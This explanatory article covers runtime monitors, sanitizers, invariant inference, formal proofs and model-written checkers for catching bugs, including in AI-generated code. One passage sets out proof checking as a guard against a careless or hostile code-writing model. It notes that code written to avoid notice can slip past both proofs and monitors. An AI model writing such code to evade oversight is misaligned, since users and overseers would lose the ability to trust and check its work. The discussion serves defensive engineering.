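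PTSan has no redzones or shadow memory, so it uses almost no extra memory. Its speed comes mostly from the compiler, which merges neighbouring checks and moves others out of loops. Without these optimisations, it would add 139.9% to running time instead of 57.2%. The main limitation is that its 16-bit numbers can distinguish only about 65,000 objects at a time. Seven of the 17 SPEC programs exceeded this limit, so some of their objects share a number and have weaker protection.

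SPEC programs do little but compute, so the checks slow them down more than they slow a server that spends much of its time waiting for the network or a disk. In tests on common server software, PTSan added too little time to measure for the web server Apache, 16% for the database PostgreSQL and 44% for the web server NGINX.

### Races between threads

Other sanitizers look for mistakes in programs that run several threads (sequences of instructions) at once. A *data race* occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one writes to it, and the program doesn't force one access to happen before the other. The outcome then depends on timing, which makes the fault hard to reproduce.

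ThreadSanitizer records the latest accesses to each memory address and tracks how threads synchronise, for example by passing a lock between them. At each new access, it checks whether this synchronisation guarantees that the earlier accesses happen first. If it does not, and one of the accesses is a write, ThreadSanitizer reports a race, even if the timing was harmless in this run. To save memory, it stores only the four latest accesses to each address, so it can lose the one that would have revealed a race.

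Two simultaneous $60 requests on a $100 payment can cause such a race in the refund service. Each thread reads the balance of $100, approves its refund and writes a new balance of $40. A programmer might protect each read and each write with a lock. This removes the data race, but both threads can still read $100 before either writes. The remaining fault is an *atomicity violation*, because the service needs to read, check and update the balance as a single unit.

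*Fast Atomicity Monitoring* (Tunç, Dong and Pavlogiannis, 2026) presents AtomSanitizer, which detects this kind of fault. Someone first has to specify which blocks of code should behave as a unit. The tool then checks whether the run is equivalent to one in which the blocks ran one after another. In the refund example, each thread read the balance before the other changed it, so each thread's block would have to come before the other's. No order allows that, so AtomSanitizer reports a violation.

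Tunç and colleagues measured both tools on 13 open-source programs. With ThreadSanitizer, the programs took 3.1 times as long on average (13.8 times in the worst case) and used 3.5 times as much memory. With AtomSanitizer, they took 4.63 times as long and used 3.83 times as much memory on average. The experiment measured only overhead, because the researchers had first removed from the specification any block that triggered a violation. Both tools work within a single program, so if the shop runs two copies of the refund service on different servers with a shared database, neither tool can detect a race between them.

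### PyMOP on 1,463 Python projects

Sanitizers check rules that hold for almost any program. Rules about the correct use of a particular library are more specific, and Shen and colleagues tested 73 of them with PyMOP, their monitoring tool for Python. They searched the documentation of Python and several popular libraries for words such as "should", "must" and "note", and decided by hand which sentences to formalise. Fifty-five of these rules concern Python itself and 18 concern libraries.

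One property comes from a security warning in Python's documentation. A program should not call os.access() to check whether a user may open a file before opening it, because an attacker could swap the file between the two steps. PyMOP found this pattern in mycli, a popular database client, in a function that reads a password from a file. The developers accepted a fix that opens the file directly and handles the error if opening fails.

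The researchers ran PyMOP during 290,133 tests from 1,463 GitHub projects, monitoring all 73 properties at once. They also compared three ways of inserting the checks. Ordinary monkey patching found 742 violations. It cannot replace functions that belong to Python's built-in types, which are written in C. An extension that can replace them found 5,813 violations, almost eight times as many. The third method combined monkey patching with rewriting each program's syntax tree, a structured form of its source code. It found 4,932 violations, but it took about 15 times as long to insert the checks and failed on 239 projects.

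Most of PyMOP's runtime overhead comes from handling events and keeping separate monitors for different objects. Shen and colleagues compared four algorithms for doing this on the 1,437 projects where all four worked. The fastest overall was the one that analyses each property in advance and creates a monitor only when the events so far could still lead to a violation. Its mean overhead was still 12.33x, with a median of 5.78x and a maximum of 848.76x. The simplest algorithm had a mean of 33.96x and a maximum of 5,500x.

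Half of the projects finished their tests in about a second without monitoring, so even these high ratios often meant a short wait. The median time for the fastest algorithm was 6.18 seconds, which is acceptable for a check on every change, but the longest was 3.69 hours.

Handling the alarms also took people's time. The team inspected 240 distinct violations from 109 projects. They classified 121 as real bugs and 103 as false alarms, and could not settle the other 16 with reasonable effort. Inspecting the violations and repairing and reporting the bugs took about 200 person-hours, or about 50 minutes per violation and an hour and 40 minutes per real bug. Some false alarms came from properties that were too strict. Others occurred because the monitor missed an event, such as a file access inside a third-party library, or because the program had a good reason to break the rule.

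Many of the real bugs were minor. The researchers reported 93 of them. By the time of the paper, developers had confirmed or fixed 44 and rejected 12. Two properties account for 57 of the 93 reports. One flags programs that search a list where a set would be faster, and the other flags random numbers generated without a fixed seed, which makes results hard to reproduce. The researchers chose which violations to inspect, so the share of real bugs may differ among the rest.

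Shen and colleagues selected projects by their libraries and test framework, not by whether AI had written the code, and the median project was almost five years old. The study therefore gives no estimate of how often AI-written code breaks these rules. It does suggest that monitoring would replace some of the work of reading code with reading alarms. An hour and 40 minutes per bug is a lot of time for a team that adopts monitoring because it has too little time for review, especially if the bug is a slow list search.

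### Monitoring an agent's tool calls

Engineers can also monitor the actions of an AI agent, such as its calls to outside tools. Ferrando timed calls to a trivial tool through his monitoring framework. A call took 298 microseconds with no monitors, 574 with one and 1,167 with eight.

With eight monitors, this call takes almost four times as long, but the added time is less than a millisecond. If a real tool call takes one second, the increase is below 0.1%. The test monitors returned their verdicts immediately, so these figures cover only the framework's overhead. Evaluating a complicated formula adds more time, and calling a language model for a verdict adds far more.

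### Making checks cheap enough to use

The simplest way to spare users the slowdown is to run the checks only during testing, which is how developers mostly use AddressSanitizer. Slow tests are tolerable even when a slow service would not be, but the checks then cover only what the tests do. If no test requests two partial refunds on the same payment, even a perfect refund monitor will not find defect B during testing.

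Another way is to insert fewer checks. Some are provably unnecessary. For example, if a program has just confirmed that an index is below 20, and the array has 20 elements, it doesn't need to check that access again. Rust makes many more checks redundant, because its compiler already rules out most memory errors outside sections that the programmer has marked "unsafe". *LITERSAN* (Xia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses Rust's rules to find the pointers that could still cause an error, and checks only those. On 28 Rust benchmarks, it added 18.84% to the running time, while two earlier tools based on AddressSanitizer added 152% and 184%. Some of the work moves to the compiler, which takes about twice as long.

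Dropping checks that are still necessary also saves time, but more errors then go undetected. In 2012, AddressSanitizer added only 26% to running time when it checked writes and ignored reads. In that mode, it would not detect a program reading past the end of a buffer and sending a customer's private data to someone else.

A few checks use so little time and memory that companies leave them on in production. The C++ standard library provides common containers, such as strings and resizable arrays. A *hardened* version of the library checks that each access stays within the container's bounds. The container already stores its length, so the check is usually a single comparison and needs no shadow memory.

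Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes how the company introduced these checks in stages. It first enabled them in tests, where they exposed hundreds of previously unnoticed bugs, then in pre-production systems to give developers time to adapt, and finally in production. According to Dargo's *C++26* (2026), the hardened library found more than 1,000 bugs in total, some of them critical for security, with an average performance overhead of 0.30%. Apple has also deployed the library across its platforms, according to Sutter's *Poll*. The new C++26 standard includes a portable version of the checks.

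Critics have questioned how much the 0.3% figure means, since the overhead of the checks might not show if Google's code were inefficient for other reasons. Chandler Carruth, a Google engineer, replied that the figure covers the company's entire main production fleet. A small number of heavily used services dominate that average, and whole teams work on removing inefficiencies from them. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) documents the performance work that was needed to roll out the checks with such low overhead.

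The hardened library has low overhead partly because it checks so little. It does not cover code that accesses memory through plain pointers, and a bounds check generally cannot detect the use of freed memory. A company can also leave the refund rule on all the time, because it takes only one comparison per refund and the service then has to wait for the payment provider anyway.

### Sampling

When a check takes too much time or memory to run every time, a team can run it on a random sample. GWP-ASan does this for memory errors. It protects only a few of the blocks that a program allocates, using forbidden pages as Electric Fence does. A single user's copy of the program will probably never trigger a report, but a common bug is likely to show up somewhere if enough people run the program.

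Sampling reduces the cost of checking roughly in proportion. If a full check would double the running time, checking 1% of requests adds about 1%, plus the cost of choosing the sample. The price is a longer wait for the first report. Suppose that a fault occurs in a fraction p of requests, that the monitor checks a random fraction s of them, and that it always recognises the fault when it checks. If requests are independent, the chance of at least one detection in n requests is:

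P = 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

Setting P to 95% and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps) ≈ 3 / (ps)

If a fault occurs in 1 of 10,000 requests, a monitor that checks every request needs about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of detecting it. A monitor that checks 1% of requests needs about 3 million. For a service that handles 10,000 requests a day, that is 300 days instead of three. The fault would also do more damage in that time, since it would occur about 300 times instead of three.

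These numbers can be misleading if the fault is not spread randomly. A bug that affects only refunds on 29 February will not appear in March, no matter how many requests the monitor checks.

When a property concerns a sequence of events, the monitor has to sample whole sequences. Suppose a $100 payment is followed by two refunds of $60 each. If the monitor picks each event independently with a probability of 1%, it receives all three events only once in a million such cases. It also raises false alarms, because when it receives a refund but not the payment before it, the balance in its state machine is still zero and any refund looks like a violation. The solution is to choose 1% of payment numbers and check every event that belongs to them.

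A sampled monitor can help developers find and fix a bug, but it cannot protect most customers who encounter the bug before the fix. If it checks 1% of payments, it can block only about 1% of overpayments.

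## Why a monitor needs the failure described beforehand

Suppose the refund monitor checks every payment and adds no noticeable delay. It will block the second $60 refund on a $100 payment. Now suppose a customer paid $120 for a jacket ($100 plus 20% tax) and the tax rate has since fallen to 19%. Because of defect C, the service refunds $119. The monitor doesn't detect the $1 shortfall because its only rule is an upper limit on refunds.

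Cases like this suggest that a monitor can catch only the kinds of failure that someone knew about in advance, though nobody has to predict each instance. AddressSanitizer, for example, regularly finds overflows that nobody predicted.

### The argument

1. A monitor reports a violation only when a run breaks one of its properties.
2. Someone has to supply those properties before the run.
3. Therefore, if a failure breaks none of the properties, the monitor does not report it.

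The first premise follows from the definition of a monitor. In the second, the "someone" can be the author of a compiler tool or the designer of a programming language, as well as a person working on the program. Some tools infer properties from earlier runs, but those properties still exist before the run that the monitor checks.

Set notation makes the conclusion more exact. Let I be the set of runs that the shop would accept if it knew everything about them, and let M be the set of runs that satisfy all the monitor's properties. Writing X \ Y for the runs in X that are not in Y:

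misses = M \ I

false alarms = I \ M

The $119 refund is in M, the set of runs the monitor accepts, but not in I, the set of runs that are acceptable. Adding a property can only remove runs from M, so it can create false alarms but not new misses. A monitor that rejected every run would have no misses, but it would be useless. Matching M to I is difficult because I exists only as a mixture of law, company policy and common sense, and nobody has a complete description of it.

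### Four things to choose in advance

The *rule* determines which runs count as violations. An engineer who worries about losing money writes an upper limit on refunds. That limit doesn't catch refunds that are too small, so someone has to anticipate that failure and write another rule to protect customers.

The events must contain the facts the rule refers to. Suppose the engineer adds a rule that the service must refund tax at the rate on the purchase date. The existing events contain only a payment number and an amount, so the monitor cannot evaluate the rule until the program also records the purchase date and the price before tax. If last month's log lacks the dates, the engineer cannot use it to check last month's refunds either.

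The *place* of the check determines which values the monitor receives. Suppose it reads each refund amount just before the service adds tax. The customer with the $120 jacket requests two partial refunds of $60 before tax, and the monitor adds them up to $120, which is within the limit. The service then adds $12 in tax to each, at the old rate of 20%, and sends the customer $144. The monitor misses defect B even though the rule and the events are both reasonable.

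Many production monitors also need a threshold, because they track a quantity such as the error rate instead of judging each run. An alarm might go off when more than 1% of requests fail. If one request in 500 lacks the field and crashes because of defect A, only 0.2% of requests fail, and the alarm does not go off. Defect C is harder to detect this way, because it reduces the jacket refund by less than 1% and affects only purchases made before the rate changed. An alarm sensitive enough to detect that in the daily refund total would probably also go off whenever customers returned fewer jackets than usual.

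### Knowing the failure, its class or the intended result

An engineer who knows the exact failure, for example that a request without a postcode crashes the service, should fix the bug. If writing a monitor required this much knowledge, monitors would be useful only for bugs that a team had chosen to leave in place or that might return after a fix.

AddressSanitizer's developers only had to describe a class of failure, access to memory that the program is not allowed to use, without knowing which programs, lines or inputs would cause it. The bounds checks in Google's hardened C++ library work the same way, and one such rule covers an unlimited number of separate failures.

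Some general rules even cover failures with no visible symptom. Deep learning libraries calculate gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. A wrong gradient need not cause a crash, but a checker can compare it with an estimate from two nearby outputs, where h is a small number:

f′(x) ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) mentions numerical gradient checks as a way to find incorrect gradients. The same check works for any smooth function, so nobody has to predict which library function is wrong.

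Even when a rule covers a whole class of failures, someone has to define that class in advance. PTSan's rule, for example, covers whole objects, so it allows access to the wrong field of the right object. A broad rule may also be wrong for a particular program, as some of PyMOP's false alarms showed.

Often people know only the result they want, not the failure or even its class. For example, *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how precisely developers tell language models what to build, includes a test that feeds random lists to a sorting function and checks that no number in the result is larger than the one after it. This catches many mistakes the developer never thought of, but a function that returned an empty list for every input would also pass. The developer also has to require that the result contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Together, the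 two conditions completely describe sorting a list of numbers, and a program can check both without sorting the list again.

Most results have no such shortcut. To check the tax on a refund, the monitor has to find the purchase date, look up the rate and repeat the calculation. It then contains a second version of the code it is checking, and both versions may misapply the tax rules in the same way.

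The intended result may also be so obvious to the user that nobody writes it down. A developer who writes for O'Reilly used the coding agent Claude Code to build an app that calculated when to leave home for the bus. The app ran without errors and predicted the wait correctly, but for a bus going in the opposite direction, because the agent had chosen the wrong stop ID. A check could have compared the bus's direction with the developer's destination, but only if someone had entered the destination first.

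### Defects A, B and C

The three defects in the refund service require different amounts of knowledge beforehand.

| Defect | What someone has to know | A rule that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| A: crash on a missing field | Programs sometimes crash | Every request receives a reply |
| B: refunds add up to too much | A shop should not return more than it received | Total refunds on a payment never exceed the payment |
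| C: wrong tax rate | Which rate the law applies to refunds | The tax refunded matches the rate on the purchase date |

The rule for defect A applies to almost any service, and a team can adopt it without reading the code. The rule for defect B is specific to payments, but it doesn't depend on how the agent wrote the service. An engineer who had never considered partial refunds could still have written it. The rule for defect C requires someone to know the correct tax treatment, and a person who knows it and thinks to write it down has already identified the point the agent got wrong.

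The rule for defect B also happens to catch some cases of defect C. If the tax rate rises from 20% to 21%, the service tries to refund $121 for the jacket. That exceeds the $120 payment, so the monitor blocks it. If the rate falls, or the customer returns only part of an order, the incorrect refund stays below the payment and the monitor misses it.

A monitor catches a failure only if the failure breaks a rule that someone stated beforehand. Whoever wrote the rule need not have foreseen the failure, its cause or the input that triggers it. Describing failures in advance matters most for code whose mistakes look like ordinary results, because those mistakes break no general rule and usually need a rule of their own.

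### How often failures are silent

The value of general rules depends on how many defects they cover. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* uses the common distinction between *crash bugs*, which produce obvious failures such as exceptions, memory errors or hangs, and *silent bugs*, which produce no immediate or obvious symptom. A silent bug may make a program return a wrong number or run more slowly than it should. To find a wrong output, a checker first has to work out the right one from the inputs and the meaning of the operation.

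*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) counts bug symptoms in the software that runs language models, not in code the models wrote, so it is useful only as a comparison.

| Symptom | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| Crash | 65% |
| Unexpected output | 13% |
| Feature failure | 11% |
| Performance anomaly | 6% |
| Hang | 4% |
| Silent error | 1% |

Crashes and hangs make up 69% of the bugs counted. A rule that every request must get a reply within a time limit would catch most of these, and perhaps some of the performance problems. Silent errors make up 1% of the count but may be more common, because a count of known bugs leaves out the ones nobody has noticed. Many of the unexpected outputs are also silent under the broader definition.

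*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports errors in AI-generated programs for Ansible, a language for configuring computers. Some programs failed to do the job at all. For example, some used a tool or package name that does not work on Debian Linux to install a Python package there.

Other errors were harder to notice. One task was to set an environment variable, a named value that other programs on the computer can read. Some of the generated programs searched a settings file for any line that began with the variable's name, when they should have searched for the name followed by an equals sign. A program that set the variable "key" could also overwrite "keys". In another task, a program locked a user's password as requested, but also changed the settings that determine when the user must reset it.

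Both programs would pass a check that they had done what the user asked, but fail a check that they had changed nothing else. The second check is general enough to write without predicting either mistake, provided the monitor can compare the settings before and after the run. Councilman and colleagues observed these errors but did not count how often each kind occurred.

The *SWE-ABS* study counts failures in AI agents' code by cause. Of its 100 hand-checked patches, 47 had wrong logic and 35 overlooked some cases, and either fault can lead to a crash or to a wrong result. If wrong logic always produced a wrong result without a crash, at least 47% of the patches would fail silently, and the share could reach 82% or more, depending on how many of the 35 did the same. This rough estimate rests on an untested assumption and applies only to patches that had already passed their project's tests.

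That last condition matters because tests remove loud defects more easily than silent ones. Suppose new code contains 100 defects in the proportions of the inference engine study, 69 loud and 31 silent. If tests catch 90% of the loud defects and 30% of the silent ones (figures invented for illustration), about 7 loud and 22 silent defects remain. The silent share rises from 31% to about 76%. Better testing can therefore leave fewer defects for a monitor with general rules to find, while the defects that need specific rules stay in the program. To get a reliable estimate for AI-generated code, researchers would have to check the same programs both with sanitizers and against complete reference answers.

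Security defects divide in a similar way. The O'Reilly article argues that no tool can find about half of them from the code alone, because the code is sound but a requirement is missing. For example, a web service may let any logged-in user delete other people's data because nobody wrote down that only administrators may do so. The figure of one half comes from a 2006 book that divided security defects evenly between coding mistakes and design flaws. As support, the article cites a 2024 study of five static analysis tools on 815 code changes that had contributed to real vulnerabilities. But only 22% of these changes escaped detection entirely, well under half. The tools performed worse than that figure suggests, because 76% of their warnings in vulnerable functions were unrelated to the vulnerability.

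Even when a failure produces an error message, people may not learn of it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers 22 incidents in one production system that runs AI agents, and reports at least 28 cases where an error signal existed but never reached a person in a usable form. New forms of the problem kept appearing at a roughly constant rate while the team added defences.

The foreknowledge argument predicts this result when a team writes each defence in response to the last incident. However, the evidence comes from a single system, and the rate might also have stayed constant because the system kept growing. In all of these cases, some component had already detected an error, but there was no rule for delivering the message.

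### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

A fault can also stay hidden even when the rule that would expose it is obvious. In July 2026, Microsoft installed a Windows fix on its gateway servers, which handle connections to the email service Exchange Online and many other Microsoft 365 services. The fix contained a defect, but the servers ran without trouble for more than three months, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). On 12 November, they began to fail in large numbers. Many customers lost access to their email from 16:20 UTC that day until 16:10 UTC the next, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the company's final report.

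In that report, Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the company blames a "latent Windows defect" that caused servers to stop responding under increased load. Three conditions together triggered it:

- Planned maintenance had reduced the available capacity.
- Traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting service, had moved to the Exchange Online gateways.
- North American traffic was at its peak.

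Microsoft says this combination is within normal operating limits and would not have caused a disruption without the defect. When servers failed, the system automatically moved their traffic to others, which then failed too. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in under two hours, according to Office Watch's account of the preliminary report. Engineers could not fix the problem by undoing recent changes, because the faulty change was months old.

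Microsoft had tested the fix. Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of the company's workplace software, said after the outage that the hardware and simulated traffic in its labs did not match the conditions the servers later faced. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) reports that the tests usually focus on older and weaker machines, where engineers expect an update to cause problems first. However, this defect did more harm on newer servers with more processing power.

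On 13 November, Microsoft described the outage as "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. In the same statement, Microsoft blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade, but its later reports gave a different explanation. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, uses the outage to argue that companies should worry about unreviewed AI code, since even conventional development let this defect through. He concedes that nobody can point to a November outage caused by AI-written code. The case is therefore evidence about hidden faults in general, but not about how often AI tools introduce them.

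Someone could have written a rule that detects the defect's effect, such as "every gateway server answers within a few seconds", without foreseeing the defect. But from July until November, a monitor checking that rule would have reported almost nothing, because the servers did answer. A monitor doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the dangerous load in advance, as a test does. However, it can detect the failure only once that load arrives, when real customers are already using the service.

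To give an earlier warning, a monitor would have needed a rule about what led up to the failure, such as a limit on memory use or waiting requests. Lamanna wrote that requests built up until the servers stopped responding, and The Straits Times reports that the servers ran out of memory. A limit on either might have given engineers some notice on the day of the failure, but not in August.

The threshold for raising an alarm also mattered, because individual servers fail regularly in any large data centre. Someone has to decide in advance how many failures, over what period, should count as a sign of something worse. The Straits Times describes about 15 hours of scattered server failures, from the rerouting of the Teams traffic until Microsoft recognised that it had a larger problem.

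### Proof before the program runs

A formal proof covers every input, including the dangerous ones, before the program runs. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, Max von Hippel, co-founder of a start-up that uses AI to turn requirements into formal statements, proposes that a language model that writes a program should also have to supply a proof that the program has the required properties. A separate program called an interactive theorem prover would then check the proof.

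Users do not have to trust the model, even if it is careless or hostile, because the theorem prover checks each step of the proof regardless of who wrote it. A second language model can review the code, but its review is not a proof. Von Hippel considers proof checking more promising than trying to train bad behaviour out of models, because the same ability can be harmful or useful depending on who uses it. A bank's engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to break into the bank's systems, and the model cannot tell which of them is lying.

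The refund limit shows what a proof adds. For a payment of amount P, let R be the total refunded so far and b the balance that the service can still refund. The goal is to show that these two statements always hold:

R + b = P and b ≥ 0

Both statements hold at the start, when R = 0 and b = P. Suppose they hold at some point and the service then makes a refund of amount a, which it does only if a ≤ b. The new total is R + a and the new balance is b − a. Their sum is still P, and the new balance is not negative. Both statements therefore hold after any number of refunds, so R = P − b ≤ P.

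This argument covers every possible sequence of refunds, including sequences that no customer will ever request. It would also reveal defect B before release, because the proof fails where the faulty service doesn't check that a ≤ b. Once the proof is complete, the program needs no extra instructions to enforce the limit, so the proof adds no runtime overhead.

The argument holds only if the service handles one refund at a time, so an engineer has to include simultaneous requests in the model or prove that they cannot happen. Likewise, a proof about the output of Microsoft's July fix would have ruled out the outage only if it also covered heavy load on servers with many processor cores.

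Proof also needs a specification, so premise 2 of the foreknowledge argument applies to it. Councilman and colleagues describe the problem using two sets of programs. U is the set of programs that would satisfy what the user really wants, and ⟦s⟧ is the set that satisfy the formal specification s. A proof can establish that a program p is in ⟦s⟧, but the user needs p to be in U. If s leaves out something the user wants, ⟦s⟧ contains programs outside U, and one of these can be proved correct even though it doesn't do what the user wants.

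Their example is the request "create a file at /some/path", which does not specify the file's contents, its owner or who may read it. A program that creates an empty file anyone can read satisfies the request, and a flawless proof would confirm this. For the refund service, a specification that covered only the refund limit would allow a proof that left the tax rate unchecked. A specification that required today's tax rate would be worse, because the proof would then certify defect C as correct behavior.

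Councilman and colleagues try to narrow the gap by writing the specification in a formal language that resembles ordinary English, so that users can check that it matches their intention. On 21 Ansible tasks, their system, Astrogator, verified correct programs in 83% of cases and identified incorrect ones in 92%. These results depend on a narrow language and on specialised knowledge of its operations. The researchers doubt that the technique would work for every programming language.

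Von Hippel concedes that code with a valid proof could still be very dangerous in some subtle way that its users failed to specify, or that nobody could specify formally. He also notes that proof costs more than having no safety system, so companies need a reason to pay for it. Code written to avoid notice is even harder to catch with proofs or monitors, because its author can look for harm that the specification leaves out.

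*The Specification Spectrum* is more pessimistic about the effort involved, and argues that a complete formal specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the program. Programmers who write code by hand work out much of the intended behaviour as they go, whereas someone who writes only the specification has to settle all of it beforehand. The paper cites projects that benefited from verification with Lean, a widely used theorem prover. These projects have tens of thousands of lines of code and still required considerable manual effort, even with help from language models.

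A team can reduce this work by proving only a few critical properties, such as the refund limit. The proved code still exchanges data with unverified databases, outside services and libraries. If the database returns the wrong amount for a payment, the proof remains valid but the customer receives the wrong refund. The proof assumes that the amount is correct, and a monitor can check that assumption on every real request by comparing the amount with the payment provider's record.

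## Finding checks for failures nobody listed

General rules catch crashes and hangs, but a mistake like defect C needs its own rule, and few teams have time to write one for every result their software produces. Researchers have looked for other ways to get specific checks. A tool can infer rules from earlier runs, a language model can write them, a new version of the program can run alongside the old one for comparison, or a statistical method can flag unusual behaviour. These methods reduce how much an engineer has to describe beforehand, but the engineer still has to describe something.

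### Inferring rules from earlier runs

An *invariant* is a condition that should hold every time the program reaches a given point. Daikon, the most widely used tool for inferring invariants, generates a large number of candidates and keeps those that the recorded runs never contradict. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, describe the procedure:

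1. Run the program, usually on its test suite, and record the values of its variables at the start and end of each function.
2. Fill in a fixed set of templates, such as "x is constant", "x ≤ y" or "the list is sorted", with the program's variables. The 2007 version had 75 kinds of invariant.
3. Discard every candidate that a recorded value contradicts.
4. Discard candidates that could easily have held by chance, and those that follow from others.

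Engineers can then insert the surviving invariants into the program as assertions.

To see roughly how the chance test works, suppose a variable x can take the ten whole-number values from −5 to 4, and the recorded runs never contain a zero. If all ten values were equally likely, the chance of getting no zero in n observations would be 0.9ⁿ. After three observations that is 73%, so the rule "x is never zero" has little support. After 50 it is 0.5%, so Daikon would report the rule if the user had set the limit at 1%.

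This test filters out rules that held by chance, but not rules that held only because the runs left out some cases. Ernst and colleagues applied Daikon to a small program that stores items in a stack. Daikon correctly inferred that the position of the top item always lies within the stack's array. It also inferred that no item on the stack is ever null, Java's value for a missing object. The program allows null items, but its test suite never included one. An assertion based on this rule would raise a false alarm the first time a user added a null item.

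The method can also learn a bug as normal behaviour. Suppose the refund service's log contains the tax rate applied to each refund, the rate on the purchase date and today's rate. As long as the rate stays at 20%, three rules fit the log: the refund rate equals the purchase-date rate, which is the correct rule, it equals today's rate, and it is always 20%. When the rate falls to 19%, the service refunds the $120 jacket, bought at 20%, at 19%. If Daikon has finished learning by then, the refund violates the correct rule and the monitor rightly raises an alarm. If the refund is part of the training data, Daikon discards the correct rule and keeps "the refund rate equals today's rate". Once somebody fixed the bug, the monitor would then raise an alarm when the service correctly refunded a similar purchase at 20%.

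Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026), in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, measured how often such rules are wrong for Daikon and a new tool, Oca. In Oca, a language model reads the source code and proposes candidates, replacing the templates. Oca still discards any candidate that a real run contradicts. Two reviewers examined 50 surviving invariants from each tool without knowing which tool had produced them, and a third person settled disagreements. They judged 38 of Daikon's invariants and 9 of Oca's to be false in general.

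The researchers also tested both tools on 25 real bugs from five Java projects. Each tool learned rules from the faulty version's test suite, without the tests that reveal the bug. A bug counted as exposed if the bug-revealing tests violated a learned rule that held throughout the fixed version's tests. Daikon exposed four bugs and Oca nine, five of them in a single project. Both tools caught a bug in a statistics function that computes a sum of squares. They had learned that its result was at least zero, and a rounding error made it return about −7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵.

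Even Oca missed 16 of the 25 bugs, although the researchers supplied inputs known to trigger each one. However, the tools could still learn a useful rule from code that contained the bug during training, because the remaining tests didn't trigger it.

Inference also takes considerable computing time. Across 11 projects, Daikon needed 47 hours and 827 gigabytes of disk space, even though the researchers had to limit it to a sample of the runs for three projects. Oca needed about nine and a half hours, 27 gigabytes and $55 of language model use.

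Having more rules can make a bug harder to find. *SemLoc* (2026) used violated rules to locate faulty lines in programs that had failed a test. The 78 invariants Daikon inferred per program ranked the faulty line first in 3.8% of programs, while the 3.4 rules language models wrote per program ranked it first in 32.2%. The comparison favours the models, which had the failing tests, while Daikon's invariants came only from passing ones. But adding Daikon's invariants to one model's rules reduced that model's success rate from 38.4% to 31.1%, because the extra rules produced violations in places unrelated to the fault.

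Daikon saves an engineer from writing individual rules, but someone still has to supply the templates, choose which variables to record and provide runs that are mostly correct.

### Having a language model write the checks

A test records what a developer wanted in one particular case. FlyCatcher, presented by Souza, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *FlyCatcher*, uses a language model to turn a test into a check that applies to any run. It works in five steps:

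1. The model reads a test and marks the calls that change the program's state.
2. It writes a checker that keeps its own record of what the state should be, called a *shadow state*. The checker updates this record after each marked call and compares it with the real state.
3. FlyCatcher confirms that the checker compiles, contains an assertion and refers to functions that exist.
4. It runs other tests from the project with the checker switched on. If one fails, the model receives the error message and revises the checker, for up to 125 attempts.
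5. Instrumentation in the running program calls the finished checker after every state-changing call.

The balance in the refund state machine is a simple shadow state. Souza and colleagues give an example from ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of servers and stores its data in a tree. One test adds a child to a node, removes it and confirms the list of children is empty. A faulty version of ZooKeeper that always returns an empty list passes this test. FlyCatcher's checker records each child the program adds, so it finds a mismatch after the first addition.

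Given 400 tests from four large Java systems, FlyCatcher produced 334 checkers that passed its own validation, and 300 of these also raised no alarm during the systems' full test suites. An earlier tool that uses program analysis without a language model produced 88. Only 48 of FlyCatcher's checkers passed validation when the model received no error messages as feedback.

Souza and colleagues made small changes to ZooKeeper's code to measure how many faults the checkers catch. The selected tests ran 1,822 of the changed lines without detecting anything wrong. With 80 checkers switched on, the same tests caught 26 of these changes, or 1.4%. This understates the detection rate, because some changes don't affect behaviour. Of 30 missed changes the researchers inspected, 18 had no effect. If the same proportion holds for the rest, about 720 real faults went undetected and the checkers caught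 roughly 3.5%. In the other 12 cases, the tests never triggered the faulty behaviour, so the checkers might catch more on a live system, where traffic is more varied.

False alarms were rare. In trials with simulated traffic and network faults, ZooKeeper's checkers raised 169 false alarms in 5.5 million calls, about 31 per million. The checkers for Cassandra, a database, raised none in 37,600 calls. But more than half of the checkers in each system never ran during these trials. Overhead ranged from 2.7% on ZooKeeper to 40.3% on HBase, another database, and each checker cost about $0.60 to generate.

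The financial technology company Ramp has used model-written monitors in production to maintain its spreadsheet product, as Ramp Labs describes in *How we made Ramp Sheets self-maintaining*. Understanding Data's *Monitor Generation from Diffs* dates that account to March 2026. When developers merge a change, an agent reads it and writes monitors for the new code. These monitors track error rates, response times and log patterns. When one raises an alarm, another agent tries to reproduce the problem and proposes a fix for an engineer to review.

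Within a few weeks, the number of monitors rose from ten, all written by hand, to more than 1,000, or one for every 75 lines of code. In the first week, they caught 40 real bugs, each within minutes of a user running into it. In one case, a customer uploaded a spreadsheet with an unusual kind of embedded image, and the program raised an exception that set off a monitor. The team had previously used an agent to test the product every night, but it kept following the same paths and missed narrow bugs like this one.

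Ramp also reports that the generated monitors had bad thresholds and that ordinary user activity set off large numbers of alarms, most of them false. The company considers the monitors "not yet reliable enough to be your only line of defense". It doesn't report how many alarms were false or how many bugs the monitors missed, so readers can't calculate a detection rate from the 40 catches. An exception or a rise in errors is also an obvious symptom, and Ramp's account does not show that the monitors would detect a refund that was a dollar short.

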